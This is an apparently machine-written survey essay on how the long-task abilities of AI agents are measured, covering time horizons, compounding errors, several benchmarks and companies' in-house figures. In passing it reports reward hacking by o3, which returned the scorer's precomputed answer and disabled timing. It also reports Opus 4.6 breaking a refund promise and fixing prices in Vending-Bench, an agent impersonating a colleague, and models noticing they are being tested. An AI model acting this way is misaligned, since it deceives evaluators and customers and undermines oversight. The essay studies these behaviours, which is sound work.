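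In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved more generally that a logistic horizon curve can come entirely from a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, whenever the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues generally found ratios in this range. The mix of tasks also affects the 80 percent horizons, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are wrong by a factor of ten.

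Repeated runs help separate the two explanations because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. The rate appeared to rise for all five leading models in METR's older data. The newer data gave weaker support for a rise, and none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

### The same steps inside a longer task

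Zhao's estimates depend on the first steps of a long task being as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The model was given a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step it had to multiply its last result by a number from one list and add a number from the other. The 24-step and 48-step versions of the task had the same first 24 steps.

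The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. With a second small model and versions twice as long, the gap was 31.5 points. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the gap in the first model and about half in the second. The task is artificial, but the results show that success on short tasks can overstate success on long ones even when every step is the same.

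An earlier experiment examined what happens as the model's own output builds up. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate executing a plan from making one. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The words were the plan and the dictionary held all the necessary knowledge, so every failure was one of execution.

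All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet when the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answered without reasoning first, it had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task needed no extra knowledge and their first-step accuracy was hardly any better.

If a model has constant step accuracy p and never corrects itself, its chance of success drops to 50 percent after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles that number of steps. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions models could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. Under the formula's assumptions, those results correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99 and 99.95 percent. A short test would almost certainly miss that gap, even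 though it corresponds to a fivefold difference in run length.

Accuracy also fell over successive turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models did well with a long, error-free record, but still got worse when it contained errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a series of errors with more errors.

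This finding holds only partly for later models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that reasoning doesn't always protect against mistakes in the context. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. Most of the openly available models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics, and telling them that the solution was wrong did not eliminate the loss. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost between zero and about six points. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because the errors in the second came from attempts at the same problem instead of earlier steps.

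The formula for run length still holds under its assumptions, but the 15-turn limit is out of date. Leading models now reason before answering, and an agent with tools could do the sums with a short program. But models still do worse on tasks with more stages. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 with its coding software scored about a fifth as much on 13-step tasks as on short ones. Compounding errors alone could produce such a drop, so it isn't evidence of self-conditioning.

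### What step counts leave out

A task with more steps doesn't necessarily resemble a real project. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's work from its depth. Work is the number of operations the task needs, and depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. The researchers gave agents a stated limit on turns and recorded the smallest limit at which a model passed. In four machine-generated datasets of supposedly long tasks, 94 percent of the solved tasks took no more than three turns.

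Test designers can build in depth, as Huang and colleagues did with 105 tasks of their own. Other features of real projects are harder to reproduce.

**Unclear goals.** People who ask for work often don't know exactly what they want. A short test can include a vague request and check whether the agent asks a sensible question. It is much less suited to goals that change because of what the work reveals. Wang and colleagues traced 13 of the 95 failures they studied to the stage when a project's goals, permissions and limits are set.

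Feedback on a long task can come late. The programmer rescuing a research project had to wait two weeks for the results of an experiment. Evaluators can replace the wait with a simulated clock, which tests whether an agent plans for the delay. But they have to program the consequences of the agent's decisions in advance, so the simulation can include only outcomes they thought of.

**Irreversible acts.** Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, which limits how many errors an agent can recover from. If a tenth of its errors are irreversible, it can repair at most nine in ten, and its chance of finishing 1,000 steps in the example at the start of this section is at most 37 percent. Restoring a backup may not help, because the agent can then repeat a payment it has already made. A short test can show whether an agent asks before deleting a database, but finding a mistake that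 occurs once in 10,000 such decisions takes a great many short tests.

**Memory.** A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On longer jobs, the agent has to work from notes or summaries. An evaluator can easily test whether the agent can use notes by shrinking the window or starting it with someone else's notes. But this doesn't test whether the agent would write down a detail in week two that it will need in week nine.

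*Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated research problems, gives some evidence that memory and planning still limit strong models. One such model solved most single questions and short research campaigns, but only 8 of 14 campaigns with eight stages, while a scripted solver solved 13. However, Sinha and colleagues found that models did better at keeping the running total when they saw only the most recent turns, because this hid their earlier mistakes.

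**Choosing what to work on.** Benchmarks assign the task, whereas a researcher may spend weeks deciding which question is worth asking. A short test could have a model choose between old research proposals and compare its picks with what happened, as long as the model hadn't been exposed to the results. But someone would already have narrowed the options, and nobody knows how most of the rejected proposals would have turned out.

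Short tests with simulated colleagues can expose some of an agent's failures in working with other people, but they can't show whether real colleagues would still trust the agent after three months. Wang and colleagues describe a 22-minute run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

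### Whether skill at short tasks carries over

Researchers disagree about whether models will become good at long work just by getting better at short work. Kokotajlo's view is that systems which had mastered half-hour tasks would need only a little more training to do long ones, and these experiments give it some support. Small gains in step accuracy greatly lengthen a run, even without practice at long tasks. Models also seem able to learn error repair on short tasks, since the median repair in Duan and colleagues' desktop tasks took two steps. If an agent can divide a project into parts and write good notes, much of the project becomes a series of short tasks.

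The opposing view is that long work needs its own training. As Ngo warned, long tasks supply little data for this. A thousand hours of running time yield a thousand scored attempts if each takes an hour, but only six if each takes a working month. It is also hard to tell from a single final score which of many decisions were good, and many real projects never produce a clear score.

Some sceptics therefore expect each round of training to lengthen the tasks a model can handle by a limited amount, without giving it a method that works at any length. They could accept that METR's horizons will keep growing and still expect much slower progress on real projects. Zhao's experiment gives some support to this view, because the models did worse on steps they could already do.

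Developers can supply some of the missing practice. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on successful stretches of their long tasks, it improved on two other command-line tests. However, every segment of their tasks had an automatic check, which a failing research project lacks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, treats it as an open question whether reliability over long tasks improves with scale.

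If the sceptics are right about training signals, models should do unusually well on tasks that are easy to check and close to their training. A 2026 analysis tested this on METR's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. GPT-5.4 graded each task on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent could easily check its score, whether the task needed new ideas, and whether it was really a collection of much shorter tasks. The analysis then compared the success rates of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, with the rates predicted from task length alone.

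The result was largely null. The three properties chosen in advance as the most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. Only one of the other properties had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on just one of three measures. Models did somewhat better on tasks they could solve by combining familiar approaches.

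This is weak evidence against the sceptics, because METR's program-scored tasks vary so little in the relevant ways. The analyst still believed that models do best on work that resembles their training and can be improved bit by bit, and suspected that the grading was too crude to detect this. A better test would compare tasks of similar length that differ much more in how clear their goals are and how soon the agent learns whether it is succeeding.

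## How long work is scored and what longer tests have found

Tests of long work differ in how clear their goals are, which largely determines how evaluators score them. When a program can't grade the result, the score depends on who judges it and what question they answer. Models of the same generation can appear close to professional standard on one of these tests and far below it on another.

### Output that a program can check

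MirrorCode, the benchmark in which agents rewrite existing programs, is scored entirely automatically. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the agent works without internet access or the original source code. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on end-to-end tests, which run the whole program. Some of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it can't pass by storing a table of correct answers. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, cryptography software and bioinformatics tools.

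Epoch AI also allows agents far more computing than usual. Many programming benchmarks stop an attempt after $1 to $10, even when the task would take a person weeks, so an agent may fail only because it ran out of budget. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days without human help.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or 3 to 25 times the longest time horizon METR reported in November. But one success doesn't show that the model would succeed on half of tasks that long.

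The best versions Opus 4.7 produced passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command for date annotations. Epoch AI treats the result as nearly perfect, but it does not count as a success under the benchmark's own standard, which requires an exact match.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56 percent and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, with three attempts per task. It allows ten times as many tokens per attempt as the original paper did for most programs, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

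Models probably do better on MirrorCode than on METR's general suite because the agent never has to guess what somebody wanted. Most errors show up as soon as the agent compares outputs, and it can undo all of them. This is close to the best case in the formula for compounding errors, where an agent that repairs 99 percent of its mistakes can continue for thousands of steps. A toolkit with 40 commands also divides fairly easily into smaller jobs.

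Memorisation of the original code may also help models, since the programs are open source and were probably in their training data. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did. Memorisation therefore can't be the main explanation, but Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it raised scores.

METR had hoped that MirrorCode would supply some of the long tasks it lacked. In a reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone at METR wrote that the tasks had turned out to be less representative of its existing suite. MirrorCode is therefore good evidence that length alone doesn't stop current agents when feedback is exact and immediate, but poor evidence about projects in which nobody can say exactly what the result should be.

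### Comparison with a professional's work

Few jobs come with a reference program, but evaluators can pay a professional to do the same job and compare the results. For *GDPval*, OpenAI (2025) asked people in 44 occupations to build tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Another member of the same occupation then reads the request, compares a model's result with a person's without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls them equal. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

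When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6 percent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 83 percent for GPT-5.4.

These figures count ties as successes, so a model that tied every comparison would score 100 percent without ever doing better than a person. They also don't show how serious the losses are. A model that loses one comparison in five because its slides look dull is far more useful than one that loses as often because it gets a patient's dose wrong. Each preference also combines different qualities. OpenAI found that Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and formatting and GPT-5 for accuracy.

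GDPval's requests also contain nearly everything the worker needs, which is uncommon in an office. When OpenAI shortened the instructions and left out some of the context, GPT-5 did worse. The model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions or revise a draft.

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists 3D modelling, architecture, video, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps among the types of work. Human evaluators compare the AI agent's files with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

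The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the benchmark has 240 projects worth a total of $144,000, or $600 each on average. The highest completion rate rose more than sixfold in eight months.

| Model | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
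| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 39 |

Fable 5's score has a standard error of about 2.4 points by the textbook formula. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is 2.6 times the standard error of the gap, so it is unlikely to be luck. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is smaller than its standard error. Some of the rise may also come from the scaffold, the software around the models, because the Center for AI Safety gave the three newest models a stronger one.

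GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measure whether a model's work is at least as good as a professional's. OpenAI had reported 83 percent on GDPval when the best rate on the Remote Labor Index was still 4.17 percent. The gap is most likely due to the type of work. GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require an agent to operate design software and then judge by eye or ear whether the result is good. The scoring rule can't explain a gap that large, and neither can length, since the median Remote Labor Index project took 11.5 hours, not much longer than a typical GDPval task.

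No real client accepts or refuses the work in either test. A client might ask for two changes and then pay for work that would count as a failure here. A client might also notice a month later that the building plans break a local rule.

### Money earned in a simulated business

A business can be scored by the money it makes, without a judge or an answer key. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the testing company Andon Labs, uses this idea. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, paying a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Each decision is easy, but it is hard to keep making them sensibly over months of simulated time, in a run that can take more than 20 million tokens.

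Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, counting unsold stock. The one person who tried the task had five hours and finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model failed in some runs. In a typical failure, the agent assumed a delivery had arrived, couldn't find the goods and never resumed running the business. One agent concluded its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

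The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the agent's context window filled up, so a shortage of memory probably doesn't fully explain them. The human attempt also shows that simulated time is different from task length, since a person can play through a good part of the simulation's months in an afternoon.

Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in late 2025, covers a simulated year and adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average bank balance of about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, so the test was far from saturated.

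A higher balance doesn't always mean better work. Andon Labs told the agent to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay it. In a version with several competing agents, it also arranged to fix prices. Both tactics can raise the score, but a real shop that used them would risk complaints and a fine. The customers and suppliers are simulated, so an agent that can talk a language model into a discount might not persuade a real wholesaler.

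### Acceptance by a project's maintainers

The two main ways of scoring work are set tests and holistic grading, in which a person judges whether the work is fit for use, not only whether it passes the tests. Programming allows a direct comparison because the same code can be scored both ways. The natural judges of code are a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' own tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but none of it was fit to merge without changes. The code often had the main functionality working but had too few tests, lacked documentation or broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time an experienced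 developer would take to do the task from scratch.

Those figures come from one model and a few successful attempts, so they don't give a reliable acceptance rate. Still, METR cites the drop from automatic to holistic scoring as one reason an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs.

In a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the score from the tests.

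As a control, the maintainers also reviewed the original human fixes, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Reviewers may be stricter in a study, or may disagree with the colleague who approved the change years ago. If maintainers accepted 34 percent of an AI's changes, the AI would therefore be doing half as well as the human fixes. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of one half already adjusts for the human acceptance rate.

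The researchers don't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. A human contributor whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again, while the agents had one attempt. The models also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

The coding company Cognition designed FrontierCode to grade code by the maintainers' standards. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a copy of the project and one issue to resolve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent's work is graded with hidden tests and a rubric, a list of criteria a maintainer wrote for the task. The rubric covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions.

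Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, the model had the best score on the benchmark, 49.1 percent. Seven months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Stricter grading explains only part of the difference, because Cognition also chose harder tasks. To separate the two effects, evaluators would have to grade the same set of changes both ways, as METR did.

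A rubric also only predicts what a maintainer would decide. Maintainers list in advance what would make a change unacceptable, but they can't foresee every way an agent might go wrong. As developers train models against such criteria, a score of 49.1 percent may overstate how many changes real maintainers would merge, though periodic reviews like METR's could detect that.

### Ratings by researchers

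Tests drawn from AI research are the hardest to check, because part of the work is deciding what counts as a good result. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some that no public model had solved, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information.

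A program would have trouble catching that second failure, because an agent that picks the wrong measure and improves it still produces better figures. Only someone who understands the purpose of the research will see the problem. METR couldn't put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, but judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

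Later evaluations kept this mixture. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and on a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The speedrun gives a clear numerical score, and it was METR's main test evidence in November, when METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary of these findings before METR approved it.

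METR's broader study, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks without a clear numerical score. One was designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The summary's headline was about models that "lag on judgment", while METR's title stresses rapid improvement. The study found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

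METR described recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can be just good enough to take seriously and still not be one that a busy researcher would use. The ratings show progress, but researchers can't estimate a doubling time from a change in verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

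In another of METR's tasks, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A benchmark for this skill, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), was also among the five tasks in METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) explain the idea behind the benchmark: nobody knows the right answer to most philosophical questions, but experts who disagree about the answer can often agree on whether a particular objection is any good.

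One item starts from an argument meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection an overall score between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only describes what somebody believes. They gave a score between 0.95 and 1 to a better objection, that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise. Claude Opus 4 missed the difference and rated the strength of the first objection at 0.9.

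Epoch AI describes a later version of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and the benchmark's makers used their disagreements to estimate that the highest realistic score is about 85. Because the score is a correlation, consistently generous ratings don't lower it if they rise and fall with the experts'.

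Cooper and colleagues warn that a model judging critiques could score well by recognising the writing style, without following the argument. In their original dataset, the long critiques they had written themselves were nearly always strong, while those written by models tended to be weak. One person also supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so agreement with the experts largely meant agreement with her.

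LMCA measures whether a model can recognise a good argument, which takes much less time than finding one. This matters for long work because researchers make such judgements constantly and often can't test them. Anthropic combines LMCA with two other benchmarks in a Conceptual Reasoning Index. It says that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify by experiment or proof, and that reducing the risks of advanced AI involves many such tasks.

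### Few runs and disagreeing judges

Evaluators get few results from long runs. MirrorCode's leaderboard has three attempts per task, and Vending-Bench averages five runs. Suppose a model's final balance in Vending-Bench varies from run to run by half its average. The standard error over five runs is then 22 percent, so a 30 percent lead over an equally variable model may be due to chance. In MirrorCode, the number of programs matters more than the number of attempts. If a model can rebuild about half of all such programs, a sample of 15 gives a standard error of 13 percentage points, however often the evaluator repeats each one.

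Deadlines make this worse. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 for ten business days each, which is less time than the 19-day MirrorCode run took.

Judging a run again is easier than repeating the run, and it shows how much good judges differ. In OpenAI's GDPval study, pairs of experts agreed on 71 percent of comparisons. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes their projects had already accepted. Such disagreement limits the score a model can reach, much as errors in an answer key do, and a model near that limit may be as good as the people judging it.

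High agreement between judges can also mislead unless it is compared with the agreement expected by chance. When the best agents completed 2.5 percent of freelance projects, two judges who each accepted that share at random would have agreed 95 percent of the time, because both would have rejected almost everything.

### Satisfying the checker instead of the purpose

Agents sometimes find a way to score without doing the task. METR (2025), in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, found that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30 percent of its attempts at RE-Bench, compared with 0.7 percent on HCAST. RE-Bench lets the agent see the scoring code, which probably explains much of the difference. In a task that asked for a faster program, o3 found the answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. When METR asked o3 whether such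 behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times, so it had evidently not misunderstood the task.

Hidden tests prevent the crudest cheating, and MirrorCode also keeps the agent offline. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs for its reviewers to check. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating. Longer runs leave more to search, and a reviewer can't read 19 days of an agent's work line by line.

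Human judges are harder to fool with a line of code, but a confident report can sway them. An evaluator with an hour to compare two spreadsheets will notice a clear layout sooner than a wrong formula on the fourth sheet. Expert judging therefore works best when the judge can run or use what the agent made.

### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would on real work. It might be more careful than usual, or hold back an ability that its developer would consider dangerous. In METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, and even named METR as the probable tester.

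METR judged it unlikely that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. METR based this judgment on the model's written reasoning and on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it trained and tested the model, so the conclusion depends on the reasoning being an accurate record and the answers being complete. METR also had access to Mythos 5.1's visible reasoning.

Long simulations give a model more chances to notice that it is in one, because weeks pass in minutes, colleagues answer instantly, and suppliers never call to complain. Andon Labs reported signs that Opus 4.6 knew its vending business was a simulation, which makes its broken promise of a refund hard to interpret. The model might treat real customers better, or it might have learned that promises are worth breaking when money is the only score. Tests built from ordinary requests, such as GDPval's, give a model fewer clues and less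 reason to behave differently, since the best response is good work whether or not the request is real.

### Cost and closeness to real use

FrontierCode and LMCA require most of their human work in advance and little to grade each additional model. At an assumed $100 an hour, writing 100 FrontierCode tasks at 40 hours each would cost $400,000, and LMCA's 2,140 expert ratings would cost about $36,000 if each took ten minutes. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index require people to grade every model. OpenAI's experts took over an hour on average to judge one GDPval comparison, so at the same rate, one judgement on each of the 220 tasks in the public subset would cost at least $22,000 per model.

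MirrorCode needs almost no human judging, but its runs are expensive. Three attempts at each of 30 tasks make 90 runs, which would cost about $23,000 at the price of the gotree run and $234,000 at the price of the 19-day run. Neither total includes the cost of human baselines.

| Test | What decides the score | Human judging for each new model | Main difference from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | Exact match with a program's output | Almost none | Few jobs have an exact specification |
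| Vending-Bench | Simulated bank balance | Almost none | Customers and suppliers are simulated |
| FrontierCode | Hidden tests and a maintainer's rubric | Little | No comments from the maintainer, no second try |
| LMCA | Agreement with stored expert ratings | Little | The model judges arguments and doesn't have to find them |
| GDPval | Blind preference of a professional | Over an hour per comparison | The request contains nearly all the context |
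| Remote Labor Index | Evaluator's view of what a client would accept | Inspection of every project | No real client, no revisions |
| METR's maintainer reviews | Maintainer's decision to merge | Review of every change | No second try |
| METR's evaluation-design task | Rating by METR's researchers | Review of every design | Small sample, one organisation's standards |

The judges in METR's evaluation-design task are the people who would use the result, so in that respect the task comes closest to real use. It is also among the hardest to repeat elsewhere, because researchers at another laboratory might want different evaluations.

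Language models could take over some of the judging. OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. That makes it a cheap way to compare versions of a model during development. But the grader may share the weaknesses of the models it grades, as Opus 4 did when it praised the bad objection to Aunt Dahlia's argument. People would still have to check a sample of the work, drawn both from the results the grader rated highest and from those it rejected.

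## How the same systems do on real work

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all use their own agents for research and programming, and in 2026 all three published figures on how much of this work the agents can do. These are real tasks that somebody needs done, but the figures are harder to interpret than test scores because nobody fixed the tasks in advance or timed people on them. Real use can also expose problems that tests miss, as when OpenAI found failures in a long-running model that its pre-release evaluations had not caught.

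### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

OpenAI published its first study, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, in September 2026. It covered tasks that research staff gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, if it could find evidence of the outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

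Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so a success in this study could be the joint work of an agent and a researcher.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes a lot of open-ended work, since it is hard to prove that an agent chose a good research question. The study hardly covers such work anyway. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of the phases of AI research, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and high-level planning made up a minimal share.

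The second study, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November and counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | Success without help, March | Success without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
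| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had updated its method, so these percentages don't continue the September graphs. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do. If they had stopped making requests that tend to fail, the success rate would have risen even with the same model. If they had instead become more ambitious, the figures would understate the improvement.

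Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, seem to be making more ambitious requests. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, also used an automated system to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to need more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This doesn't show whether requests became harder within each of OpenAI's time bands.

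Success depended at least as much on the kind of work as on the month. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Task length could explain some of that difference, but the range suggests that no single success rate represents the agents' general level.

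Counting interventions has drawbacks too. A researcher who steps in early may interrupt an agent that was about to fix its own mistake, which makes the agent look worse than it is. A busy researcher may accept flawed work without comment, which makes the agent look better than it is.

Researchers find the agents useful. By October, each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, on average, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep frontier agents for three months. But researchers also complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for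 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Figures from Google DeepMind and Anthropic

According to Google DeepMind's October 2026 model card for Gemini 4 Argon, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer the agent or contribute to the work. Decrypt summarised these figures in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

That leaves about 12 percent that agents handled alone, far below OpenAI's 46 percent. But OpenAI's figure is a share of tasks that somebody had chosen to give to an agent, while Google's is a share of code changes. Google's 88 percent also combines changes that needed one sentence of guidance with changes that a person mostly wrote.

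The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weighted tasks by human working time, so one eight-hour task counted as much as eight one-hour tasks. Claude gave some of the ratings, and it may share blind spots with the model whose work it was rating.

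### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

These in-house figures look small beside METR's time horizons. The technologist and author Ramez Naam (2026) estimated the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80 percent success, he estimated that horizons derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for similar models. For the best model available on 1 September, he put the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies in-house horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

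Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, whereas real work is messy. He therefore thinks forecasters should rely less on METR's trend and more on company data.

He inferred the 26.7-hour figure by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons; METR did not measure it. Horizons grow exponentially over time while the index rises by a roughly steady amount, so a small error in a model's score becomes a large error in hours.

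METR's own results suggest that a ratio of 133 is probably several times too high, but that Naam's ratio of 33 is plausible. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but at 50 percent success. METR's horizons at 80 percent success have usually been four to six times shorter, which would make the longest one about 4.5 to 7 hours, or 23 to 34 times Naam's 12 minutes for OpenAI.

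OpenAI's published percentages also allow a rough check on the in-house side. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's type of curve to the two time bands, with their tasks treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints). The last two rows assume that a fixed share of requests was impossible for any agent to complete.

| OpenAI's in-house results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
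|---|---|---|
| March | 51 min | 13 min |
| October | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| October, if 15% of requests were impossible | 3 h 31 min | 34 min |
| October, if 30% of requests were impossible | 5 h 39 min | 1 h 17 min |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. But both bands lie above two hours and have success rates below 50 percent, so calculating an 80 percent horizon from them means extrapolating to much shorter tasks. The 50 percent horizon needs far less extrapolation, and the gap there is smaller, with METR's 27 hours about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes.

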